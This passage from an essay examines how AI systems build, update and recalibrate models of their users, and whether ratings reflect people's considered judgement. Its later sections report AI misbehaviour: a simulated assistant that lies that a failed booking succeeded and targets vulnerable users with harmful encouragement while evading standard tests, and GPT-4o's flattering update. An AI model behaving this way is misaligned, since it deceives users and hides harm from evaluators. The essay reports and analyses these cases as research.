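The AI's portrait also depended on what had come up in conversation. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, what the AI learned about her would mostly concern her job. Another rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject. When he read this reasoning, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

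Silence on such a subject is weak evidence that someone doesn't care about it. Suppose 20% of people who care about national stability would mention it in a month of friendly chat, and so would 5% of those who don't care. Silence then multiplies the odds that someone cares by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which is too small a change to justify moving from a 5 to a 2.

The AI also read too much into what people did mention. It rated one man low on the importance of wealth, partly because he had talked about a cheap kebab. It gave a woman who said she lived as if she were "embarrassed to exist" 6 out of 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%. She had given herself a 3 and explained that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

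Another woman gave herself a 5 for caring about nature, while the AI gave her a 2. She thought the gap was fair because she cared a lot but did little about it. The AI's score may describe her conduct accurately but not the values she stands by.

### Ninety days at work

Messages people send at work are probably a better guide to their behaviour than their chats with a bot. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) used 90 days of meeting transcripts and messages from each of 20 employees at one large organisation. The ASPECT system uses a language model to look for examples of one communication trait at a time, such as humour or anger. It then uses those examples to score the employee from 1 to 5 on a standard questionnaire. The employees had already rated themselves at work on the same 92 items, which gave 1,840 pairs of ratings.

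ASPECT matched the employees' own ratings 24% of the time and was off by 1.39 points on average. A system that always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 points if people used the whole scale evenly. ASPECT was somewhat better at ranking each person's traits by strength, with an average rank correlation of 0.39.

The model's errors tended to flatter people. It rated them 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves on preciseness, which includes being structured and thoughtful, and 0.40 points lower on verbal aggressiveness. For preciseness, the average overestimate was as large as the average size of its errors, so it rated practically everyone at least as highly as they rated themselves.

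Part of the reason is that people edit messages at work and try to sound organised. ASPECT also gave low scores by default when it found no examples of a trait, mostly for unattractive traits. The default seemed to work well for anger, and several employees agreed that they didn't lose their temper at work. An outburst would probably show up in 90 days of transcripts, whereas concern for national stability might never come up in conversation with a chatbot.

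Some of the behaviour ASPECT recorded came from the employees' roles. One person dominated conversations because directing them was part of the job. Another spoke a lot in meetings but wasn't comfortable doing so. A model can therefore have a lot of data about how someone behaves in one setting and still be wrong about how they tend to behave elsewhere. ASPECT also took sarcasm literally and attributed other people's comments to a meeting's host.

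### Learning something or giving way

The employees next reviewed the ratings trait by trait, with supporting quotations in front of them. In 411 reviews, they agreed with ASPECT in 141, defended their own rating in 142, adopted ASPECT's score in 31, settled on a compromise in 42, and gave no clear verdict in 55. Elsewhere, Shang and colleagues say that 99 reviews (24%) ended in a search for middle ground, and don't explain the difference. The figure of 42 is probably safer because it comes from a breakdown that adds up to 411. Using that figure, employees moved at least partly towards ASPECT's score in 73 (34%) of the 215 reviews where they disagreed with it and reached a clear verdict.

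Some of these employees seem to have learned something. One had said they didn't often make people laugh, then saw examples of themselves doing so. Another had rated themselves 1 out of 5 for ingratiation, which they took to mean sycophancy. After seeing that the examples included routine compliments, they changed their rating to 2–3, still below ASPECT's 4. They understood the question better and did not simply accept ASPECT's answer.

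Other revisions are harder to interpret. One employee decided that they had been "a little harsh" on themselves about being structured, and another said they would raise their own rating. Both may have underrated themselves, or they may have accepted ASPECT's high scores because they were flattering. ASPECT gave nearly everyone a high score for structure, and those scores had a slightly negative correlation with people's own ratings, so a high score was weak evidence of how structured any one person was.

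A change towards a less flattering score is somewhat better evidence of learning. After ASPECT's examples reminded one employee of a meeting where they had felt uneasy, they admitted they had been more tense than they had thought. Flattery can't explain this change, although deference to the machine still could.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) discusses participants in the chatbot study who revised their view of themselves as soon as they read the AI's reasoning. The paper calls this a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. That description fits the man who began to doubt that he cared about his country's stability, but it fits less well for participants who found they had misread the survey, because their first answers were mistaken.

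ASPECT also outperformed self-description in a blind test in which the employees ranked replies to ten workplace scenarios. They put the reply based on ASPECT's profile first in 42.5% of cases, the reply that used no personal information first in 32.5%, and the reply based on their own ratings first in 25%. But ASPECT's replies also drew on excerpts from the employees' real conversations, which the replies based on their own ratings did not. The result therefore does not show that ASPECT knew the employees better than they knew themselves.

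### False accounts that people accept

In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and then gave them all the same text, presented as their individual results. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists have since repeated the experiment many times. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes the effect as accepting vague, general descriptions as uniquely true of oneself, and links it partly to people's attention to the positive. The middling scores for answers based on random values may be a weak form of this effect.

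People also accept specific false claims about what they have just chosen, although a specific description backed by quotations should be harder to accept by mistake. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two women's faces and then explained their choice. In some trials, the experimenters secretly handed them the photo of the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, which researchers call *choice blindness*.

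The effect occurs with moral opinions as well as with slight preferences between strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with statements on subjects such as government surveillance. A concealed slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed surveillance appeared to have supported it. Participants read their answers aloud and explained them. Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, but 69% of them accepted at least one. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but about a third of the reversals went uncorrected even among the most extreme ratings.

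A recent experiment with AI-written text produced an even higher rate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, then showed them the rejected one under a heading that labelled it as their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 people missed all four of theirs. They could not see the two answers side by side at that point and had little reason to care about either, so the figure may exaggerate how easily they would accept a false claim about their own values.

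These experiments suggest that when users review AI-made profiles, a good explanation from them may prove little. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* cites earlier comparisons that found no significant difference between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices. On Moran's account, the participants who defended a reversed opinion were also answering the wrong kind of question. They were explaining a rating they thought they had given, rather than considering surveillance and making up their minds about it. Asking users "Why are you like this?" in a review invites the same sort of explanation.

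Accepting false feedback can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which false feedback about faces carried over into people's later choices, and reversed political answers shifted their voting intentions. *The right face at the wrong place* suggests several causes, including memory and a wish to be consistent. Someone who accepts a mistaken profile may therefore come to fit it and later agree with it sincerely.

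### Separating insight from suggestion

The ASPECT employees moved towards its scores in 34% of their disagreements, but that figure doesn't show how often they were right to do so. Suppose ASPECT was right in half of those disagreements. The same 34% could then come from very different groups of people:

| Reviewers | Accept a correct score | Accept a wrong score | Accepted overall | Accepted scores that are correct |
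|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond only to good evidence | 68% | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Respond partly to suggestion | 50% | 18% | 34% | 74% |
| Respond only to suggestion | 34% | 34% | 34% | 50% |

To distinguish these groups, researchers need to know how often people accept wrong scores. They could ask participants to rate themselves first, as both studies did, and then randomly alter some of the AI's scores before the review. Suppose some employees rate their own talkativeness at 3 and the AI gives them a 4. Half would see the 4 and half would see a 2, each with an equally fluent explanation and real quotations. If both halves revised their ratings equally far towards the score they saw, they would be responding to suggestion. If only those who saw the 4 revised their ratings, the evidence would probably have persuaded them.

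*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains why random assignment matters in a different experiment, and the same reason applies here. When an experimenter assigns a supposed choice at random, it can't reflect what the person already preferred, so researchers can isolate its effect. They would have to correct the false scores soon afterwards, since the choice-blindness experiments suggest that the scores could alter later behaviour.

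This test still assumes that the AI's real score is more accurate than the altered one. For a tendency such as talkativeness, researchers could check this by measuring how much each person speaks in meetings over the following month, or by asking colleagues. This check matters because people may also edit a profile until they like it without making it more accurate.

Ordinary mistakes by AI systems offer another test. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts statements in AI-made profiles by how well the evidence supports them. "The user enjoys rock climbing" is well supported if the user has described a wonderful climbing trip. The claim that a software engineer has a modern, functional apartment is a stereotype. If a user has mentioned climbing and a cat, the claim that they are looking for a partner who shares their passion for adventure is fabricated. If people accept fabricated statements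 that researchers know are false as readily as well-supported ones, their approval of the rest of the profile is little evidence that it is accurate.

No outside measure can settle what someone stands by, so the review has to help them think about the question itself. *AI and My Values* recommends explanations that give reasons for and against a conclusion, show uncertainty and link to the original messages. The man who never talked about national stability might also consider whether he would care if his country became unstable. Researchers could ask him again later without showing him the profile. If he gave the same answer, and his reasons were about his country rather than the AI's description of him, that would be fairly good evidence that he stood by it.

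A user model could also store the two kinds of claim separately. The clip reader's app might have one entry for "picks clips on 70% of evenings" and another for "has decided to read more", and use the log to revise only the first. If the reader went a year without opening an article, the second entry might still be true, but the app would have good reason to ask the reader whether it was.

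## Do stored models of users change when the user does?

An app can ask a user whether an old decision still holds, but the answer only helps if the app applies it to every part of the user model that depends on that decision. A chatbot may have several such parts, because it can store the same information in a saved note, a summary and the conversations used to write them.

### From a remark to a meal plan

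A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so separate software saves text about the user and puts it into later prompts. That text is the user model. The process generally has five steps. As an example, suppose the injured marathon runner in the Hindustan Times article tells the chatbot about her torn ligament, which she never does in the article.

| Step | In January | After the injury in June |
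|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The software saves "is training for a marathon" | It saves "has a torn knee ligament" as a separate fact, or misses a vague remark such as "no running for me this year" |
| Compression | It condenses several entries into "very active, needs large, high-carbohydrate meals" | The summary doesn't mention the marathon, so a search for entries that the injury contradicts may miss it |
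| Storage | It keeps the entry and the summary | It corrects the entry and keeps the summary |
| Retrieval | A request for dinner ideas brings up the summary | The request still resembles the summary more than it resembles a torn ligament |
| Insertion | The summary goes into the prompt with her question | If the injury goes in too, the model has to work out which statement is current |

The old belief is hardest to find after compression. The runner could delete "is training for a marathon" and reasonably think she had fixed the problem, but the line about large meals would still shape her dinners. That line has no obvious connection to her knee, so both she and the software could miss it.

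The error can also reinforce itself. If the chatbot gives her a runner's meal plan and she thanks it, software that summarizes past conversations may treat the exchange as new evidence that she eats like a runner.

A chatbot can accept a true correction and then apply it to unrelated questions. Brian Del Rosario, whose chatbot brought up his diet on holiday, wanted it to leave his wife out of a future trip, so he told it that they had separated. It then linked his busy schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce, and he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

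### What ChatGPT writes down

Users rarely choose what goes into these models. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who donated their data. They searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "store" and found that users had asked to save or change something in only 84 cases, with ChatGPT initiating the other 96%.

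A keyword search can miss unusual requests, but a larger study that searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings found nearly the same share. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of entries without a request.

Dash and colleagues also had a language model classify the entries, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a wish, a plan, a feeling or a belief. Of these, 73% recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded emotions. An entry such as "User wants to focus on improving self-regulation" counts as psychological even if ChatGPT only repeated what the person said.

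In a separate check of each entry against its source, the language model classified 77% of entries as stated by the user, directly or in other words, and another 14% as following logically. It found weak support or none for the remaining 9%, though some of these may have come from uploaded files it couldn't access. In one weakly supported case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

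An entry can match its source perfectly and still go out of date. For example, "Is training for a marathon" could be accurate in January but wrong by June. Dash and colleagues classify desires and intentions as durable, and interpret the high share of these entries as a sign that ChatGPT favours lasting information. But many intentions expire on a known date, such as the trip to Singapore in July that OpenAI gives as an example of something a user might ask ChatGPT to remember.

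Stored models also make the opposite error of recording a passing state as a permanent trait. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory tended to turn temporary symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. Someone who asked about poor sleep during one stressful week might end up with a record of a sleep disorder.

Errors in old entries may also carry over into new ones. On average, 70% of the words in an entry also appeared in the conversation it came from, including any entries ChatGPT had already made from that conversation. The figure rose to 84% when Dash and colleagues added entries from the user's past conversations to the comparison, and they suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. This is weak evidence, because a longer text will contain more matching words anyway.

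### Holding on to facts and replacing them

Testing whether a memory system keeps up with someone requires a long record of their life and a list of what changed, but privacy concerns usually make such data unavailable. *DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore simulated 15 months of activity across 16 apps for ten users, each with about 1,770 recorded actions. The users' circumstances, habits and preferences changed for reasons such as a new season or a new job. No record stated a user's profile outright, so a memory system had to infer it from messages, purchases and searches.

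At the end of each quarter, Xie and colleagues asked five memory systems, all using the same language model to write their answers, to describe the user as they were at that point. The descriptions' scores fell as the history grew from 3 months to 15, by 4.4 points out of 100 for the simplest system and 16.7 for the worst affected. Preferences accounted for most of the decline. Xie and colleagues explain that users rarely state a preference directly, so the system has to pick it out from faint signs scattered across many records, which gets harder as unrelated records pile up.

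One simulated user preferred to learn from technical white papers and webinars, and a single email revealed this. A system called SimpleMem found the email and answered correctly for the first three quarters. By the fourth, repeated records of workshops and cooking had crowded it out. In the fifth, although the preference had not changed, SimpleMem described the user as liking hands-on learning and didn't mention white papers.

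A memory system has to retain facts like this one and replace others, and a method that helps with one task can hinder the other. A system called A-Mem adds a linked note each time a habit recurs, which makes the habit easier to find, and by the end it was the best at recalling old habits that were still current. But it also merges new statements into existing notes, and it became the worst of these four at taking in preferences that had just changed:

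| Memory system | What it does with a new statement | Score after 6 months | Score after 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Stores it beside the old one | 88% | 63% |
| Plain search (RAG) | Stores it beside the old one | 85% | 59% |
| SimpleMem | Merges related records | 89% | 47% |
| A-Mem | Merges it into an existing note | 89% | 39% |

Xie and colleagues think that merging makes old and new information harder to tell apart as records accumulate. The scores fit this explanation, though the systems also differ in other ways. The runner's merged note might read "keen runner with a knee injury", and a model could still use it to plan meals suited to a runner.

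Xie and colleagues attribute over 93% of the failures to memory rather than to the model that wrote the answers. They sampled failures from each system and gave another language model the question, the correct answer and the evidence cited for the system's answer. The evidence was complete and unambiguous in only 2% to 7% of cases, so a better answering model would have helped little.

That figure covers both what a system stores and what it retrieves, and the difference matters for habits. When a question named the type of habit, the five systems scored between 52% and 57%. When they had to recognise from "Sunday 9:15, coffee just poured" that it was time for the user's weekly budget review, they scored between 5% and 10%. The systems had stored the routine but failed to retrieve it from a description of the scene. The method may also count it as a memory failure when the answering model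 received a useful record but didn't cite it.

Real conversations are messier than simulated ones because people hint and pretend. If a middle-aged professional once role-played as a student, for example, an assistant shouldn't put the student's details in his résumé. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *AlpsBench* from 2,500 real dialogues with chatbots, and human annotators checked the facts to be remembered. In the updating test, a model received a stored memory and a new conversation, and had to decide whether to keep the memory, add to it or change it.

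Even the strongest models reached a ceiling on updating. They were also unreliable at extracting traits that users had only implied, and retrieval became much less accurate as irrelevant memories accumulated. Adding an explicit memory system improved recall, but didn't always make answers fit the user's preferences better. The original dialogues are real, but GPT-5.2 generated the new conversations for the updating test and people then checked them, so the updating result is weaker evidence about how people reveal a change of mind in their own words.

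### A bad week or a change of mind

Software that accepted every new statement at once would also make mistakes. Suppose the runner comes home soaked one Sunday and types, "I'm done with running." If the software deletes the marathon from its memory, the advice it gives her will be wrong by Tuesday, when she is training again. *Recalibration* means revising a user model to bring it closer to what the person would stand by, and the latest remark may be a poor guide to that.

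People's behaviour drifts over time. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the Amazon reviews of each of 100 people into five consecutive periods. The pattern of star ratings differed 2.7 times as much between the first and last periods as between random samples of the same person's reviews. Kim and Kim don't assume that every such difference is a change in preference, since someone may have bought worse products.

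Their method updates a personal model only on writing that looks new. It gives high scores to well-formed text that the personal model predicts worse than a general model does, and trains on the highest-scoring examples. This improved the match with what people wrote next by 8% compared with training on everything. The method filters out gibberish and familiar material, but a clear, angry review written on a bad day could also score highly because it is both new and well formed. Software can identify a passing mood only by checking whether it lasts.

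Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, make time part of the memory itself. Their system files each preference as lasting, tied to a context, or passing. If nothing confirms an entry, the share of its confidence that remains after *t* days is

exp(−γ*t*)

where γ is 0.01 for lasting entries, 0.1 for contextual ones and 0.5 for passing ones. A learned factor adjusts the result. After a week, the three kinds keep 93%, 50% and 3% of their confidence. After six months, a lasting entry still has 17% and the others have practically none.

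How long an entry lasts therefore depends on how the system files it. The marathon entry fades within a couple of months if it is filed as a training project and she doesn't mention it again, but it is still there half a year later if it is filed as part of who she is. Fading can also remove information that is still true, since a nut allergy filed under one dinner party would disappear just as quickly.

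The system overwrites a lasting entry only after confident statements in two separate sessions, or three in one session. This would keep the runner's plan from being overwritten because of her wet Sunday, but after the injury she would have to repeat herself. When the system is unsure, it can ask her, though it is limited to about one question every twelve turns.

In simulated conversations, a system that favoured recent statements followed 85.7% of genuine changes, but it also accepted 41.2% of the sarcastic remarks, typos and weak hints that should have changed nothing. Hossain and colleagues' system followed slightly fewer genuine changes, 83.5%, but accepted only 8.9% of those remarks, typos and hints.

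Hossain and colleagues also collected real histories from 40 people, who each used an assistant without long-term memory in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. At the end of each session, participants labelled every preference the software had extracted as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. The researchers then ran the same histories through several memory systems, including their own. In a blind comparison, participants rated the responses from their system at 4.1 out of 5 on average, against 3.8 for a system that simply replaced any entry a new statement contradicted.

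That is a small but fairly clear improvement (95% interval for the difference 0.1 to 0.5). The labels are weaker evidence of lasting preferences, because participants gave them on the same day. The runner might label "I'm done with running" as genuine on Sunday and disown it on Tuesday. Participants also saw only what the software had extracted, so the labels can't be used to identify preferences it missed. Three weeks is also a short time to study values that the researchers themselves say change over months. Asking participants to label the same statements again a few months later would show how many of the "genuine" preferences had lasted.

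### Stored traits in unrelated answers

An out-of-date entry does more damage if it affects answers on other subjects. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, tested whether a stored trait changes a model's reasoning when it should make no difference. They chose 422 questions, such as practical and ethical dilemmas, that have no single correct answer and don't depend on who is asking. Before each question they inserted a statement about one of ten kinds of user trait, such as age, occupation or disability, much as a chatbot's memory would.

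A language model then labelled each step of the written reasoning with one of 11 categories, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. The researchers compared the sequence of labels with the sequence for the tested model's reasoning without the trait. The two would differ if, for example, the trait led the model to discuss someone's feelings where it had otherwise discussed legal risk.

Meaningless filler made no significant difference in their validation tests, but every kind of trait did on all four models. On one measure, the average shift was between 0.35 and 0.49 standard deviations for GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, and between 0.75 and 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-4B. Disability and being transgender were usually among the three traits with the largest effects, while age and education tended to have smaller effects.

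Human raters found the answers less helpful and less focused, so at least some of the shifts in reasoning did harm, though the final answers often remained plausible. A different line of reasoning isn't necessarily worse, and the steps a model writes down may not be how it reached its answer. Fang and colleagues reduced the effect by retraining models, with mixed results for the models' other abilities.

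The problem is also hard for a user to notice when the answers are plausible. The Hindustan Times article describes someone who once mentions being worried about money. Weeks later, a chatbot steers them towards better-paid jobs instead of more suitable ones, without showing which memory it used. If a pay rise had ended the worry by then, the advice would rest on an outdated belief, and nothing in the answer would prompt the user to correct it.

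### What deleting an entry does

The main products now let users inspect and change at least part of the stored model of them. Besides correcting ChatGPT's memory summary, users can tell it when to bring up stored information, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. A related feature shows which information ChatGPT used to personalise an answer, and lets the user edit or delete it. This could help the runner more than the summary does, because she could start from a bad meal plan and look for its cause.

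In the Hindustan Times article, Google said users can block specific information from resurfacing while keeping personalisation on. Microsoft said Copilot users can update or delete individual memories, delete everything, or turn memory off. Anthropic declined to comment, but Claude has a settings page where users can review and delete what it has stored.

Many users don't know about these controls or never check them. Even careful readers may miss errors, since people accept some false descriptions of themselves. Some users instead limit what each chatbot knows about them. Mike Taylor, a technology consultant, turned memory off so that he knows exactly what affects the answers he gets. A chatbot that knew he was a British expat had recommended a "proper pint" at a local bar, when he wanted American dive bars. Del Rosario uses separate chatbots for different parts of his life.

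None of the companies say in the article whether deleting an entry also removes what the software has inferred from it. It may not, because ChatGPT draws on past conversations as well as saved entries. The runner's January conversations could still reveal the marathon after she deletes the entry, and a later summary could restore it. To remove inferences reliably, the software would have to record which entries and conversations each one came from, and delete or rewrite it when those change. Hossain and colleagues' system already stores links between entries that support or contradict one another, which would be a useful start.

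Their system can also remove an entry, generate the answer again and measure the difference, which could test whether a deletion worked. A user can try a rough version by deleting "is training for a marathon", opening a new chat and asking for a week of dinners. If the portions would still suit a marathon runner, the information is probably still stored somewhere else.

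## Does the feedback people give reflect their considered judgement?

Suppose the runner deletes the marathon from her user model and every trace of it disappears. The deletion improves the model only if she would stand by it, and she probably would, since she knows about her knee. The clip reader, however, might delete "likes celebrity clips" out of embarrassment and miss the clips within days.

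Most of the feedback that systems learn from is less deliberate than a deletion. The main kinds differ in what they measure and in how much the person knows when giving them:

| Feedback | When the person gives it | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement, such as watching or replying | During use | What holds their attention |
| Immediate rating, such as a thumbs-up | Just after an answer | How good the answer seems before they act on it |
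| Hindsight rating | After seeing the consequences, real or simulated | How satisfied they are with the result |
| Edit to the user model | While reading a description of themselves | Whether the description seems right |

### What Twitter selected and what users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares a feed ranked by predicted engagement with what users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it.

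In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed as a baseline, since a feed may be full of angry tweets simply because the user follows angry people. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

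Overall, users preferred the algorithm's tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations below the baseline. Both differences are small. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted.

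The political tweets the algorithm selected were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than the baseline's. Anger may hold people's attention without giving them anything they value, as moreish content does in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on people's answers would look like. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

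Some people might stand by that feed on reflection, since they have no obligation to read their opponents in their free time. Others might want to hear from the other side but still say no to each tweet, because they can't express a preference about the mix by judging tweets one at a time. The researchers also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and few of those may have been civil tweets from opponents.

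In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers themselves decided that hostility should count against a tweet.

The survey answers are more deliberate than a click, but participants gave them for about twenty tweets in a row. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

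### The update that users liked

People who rate a chatbot's answer at least have to form an opinion of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that gave such ratings more influence. In the final stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

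OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model had started to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.63. The flattering answer scores higher once the ratings count for more than 25%.

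Tests before the release did not prevent it. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. The trial measured users' approval, which the new training signal also rewarded, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the wrong target.

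The episode doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent information. OpenAI gave no figures and called its explanation an early assessment. Its earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good. That is probably wise, but it means relying on the company's judgement where it conflicts with what users seem to like.

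### Learning whom to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already isolated the effect of ratings in simulations. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model trained to behave safely. Simulated users talked to it and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training made the approved responses more likely and the others less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle several times.

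In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

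In one experiment in a therapy-like setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged behaviour such as drug use in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Averages can easily hide this. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval among that 2% from 50% to 90%. Approval across all users then rises by only 0.8 percentage points, and the other 98% have no reason to complain. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference between this model and the original.

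A detailed user model could make such targeting easier, because it may contain the information that shows who will respond. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, since the chatbot usually knows nothing about them. A system that serves one person and learns from that person's ratings doesn't have this protection.

The study used simulated users, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful answers. It therefore shows that a model can learn through training to identify such people if they exist, but not how many there are. The models were small and are now old, though the researchers got similar results with a somewhat larger one.

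### Approval and regret in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or lead them to adopt value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user is the target of a conspiracy, declare that their partner is toxic, or write a romantic message for them word for word.

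A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate over the previous year. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across topics, so users rating relationship advice kindly, for instance, would not explain it.

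Some rated conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In these, users who had adopted a false belief gave a thumbs-up more often than average, but those who had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs gave one much less often. In the larger sample, people who had sent messages that Claude drafted sometimes wrote back that "it wasn't me", while most of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory kept believing it.

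The difference makes sense, because people can report regret but not an error they haven't noticed. But the low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because the classifier identified those cases partly from expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down. Regret may also come too late to affect a rating. If someone sends a message on Monday and wishes on Thursday that they hadn't, Monday's thumbs-up still counts as approval.

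High ratings don't prove the users were mistaken, either. Sharma and colleagues accept that people may want to defer to a chatbot. Someone who dreads writing difficult messages might be glad, even on reflection, to have Claude write one. The study also has no ratings of the answers these users could have received instead.

Training may not pass on all the bias in users' ratings. Companies often train a *preference model*, which learns to predict people's judgements and then scores a chatbot's responses. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. When the model picked the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt, the share of disempowering answers barely changed. So it seemed less biased than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to prevent disempowering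 answers.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

One way to get better ratings is to ask people after they know how the advice turned out. But this is slow, and it is hard to justify letting people suffer from bad advice so that a company can collect their ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating the consequences of an answer and showing them to people before they rate it.

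Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. The chatbot can admit this, or it can claim that one of them does. In Liang and colleagues' scoring, buying nothing is worth 0, buying something unsuitable is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable option is worth 1. If the chatbot's claim makes the shopper 90% sure that the television is suitable, the two answers compare as follows:

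| | The chatbot admits it | The chatbot lies and the shopper buys |
|---|---|---|
| Value the shopper expects after the conversation | 0 | 0.8 |
| Value once the shopper knows the facts | 0 | −1 |

An immediate rating rewards the lie because it depends on a prediction that the chatbot has influenced. In the proposed method, the shopper still acts on the chatbot's advice, but a separate simulation then works out the result without relying on what the chatbot said. Exaggerating therefore doesn't improve the chatbot's rating, even if the simulation is wrong about televisions.

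Liang and colleagues first trained chatbots with a language model playing the customer. When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the true value of customers' decisions fell below zero. Both rose when the chatbots were trained on hindsight ratings. Hindsight ratings also led to better decisions when the chatbots recommended restaurants or advised students on courses.

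The researchers then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, 100 per chatbot, and gave each person a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Participants asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| How the chatbot was trained | First rating | Second rating | True value | Regret rate |
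|---|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| On hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The initial ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the first chatbot, the initial ratings also did not correlate significantly with how good people's decisions were.

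This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings, but weaker evidence about reflective preferences. The researchers gave participants their requirement, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. Only buyers learned anything new, and that was a single relevant fact a few minutes later.

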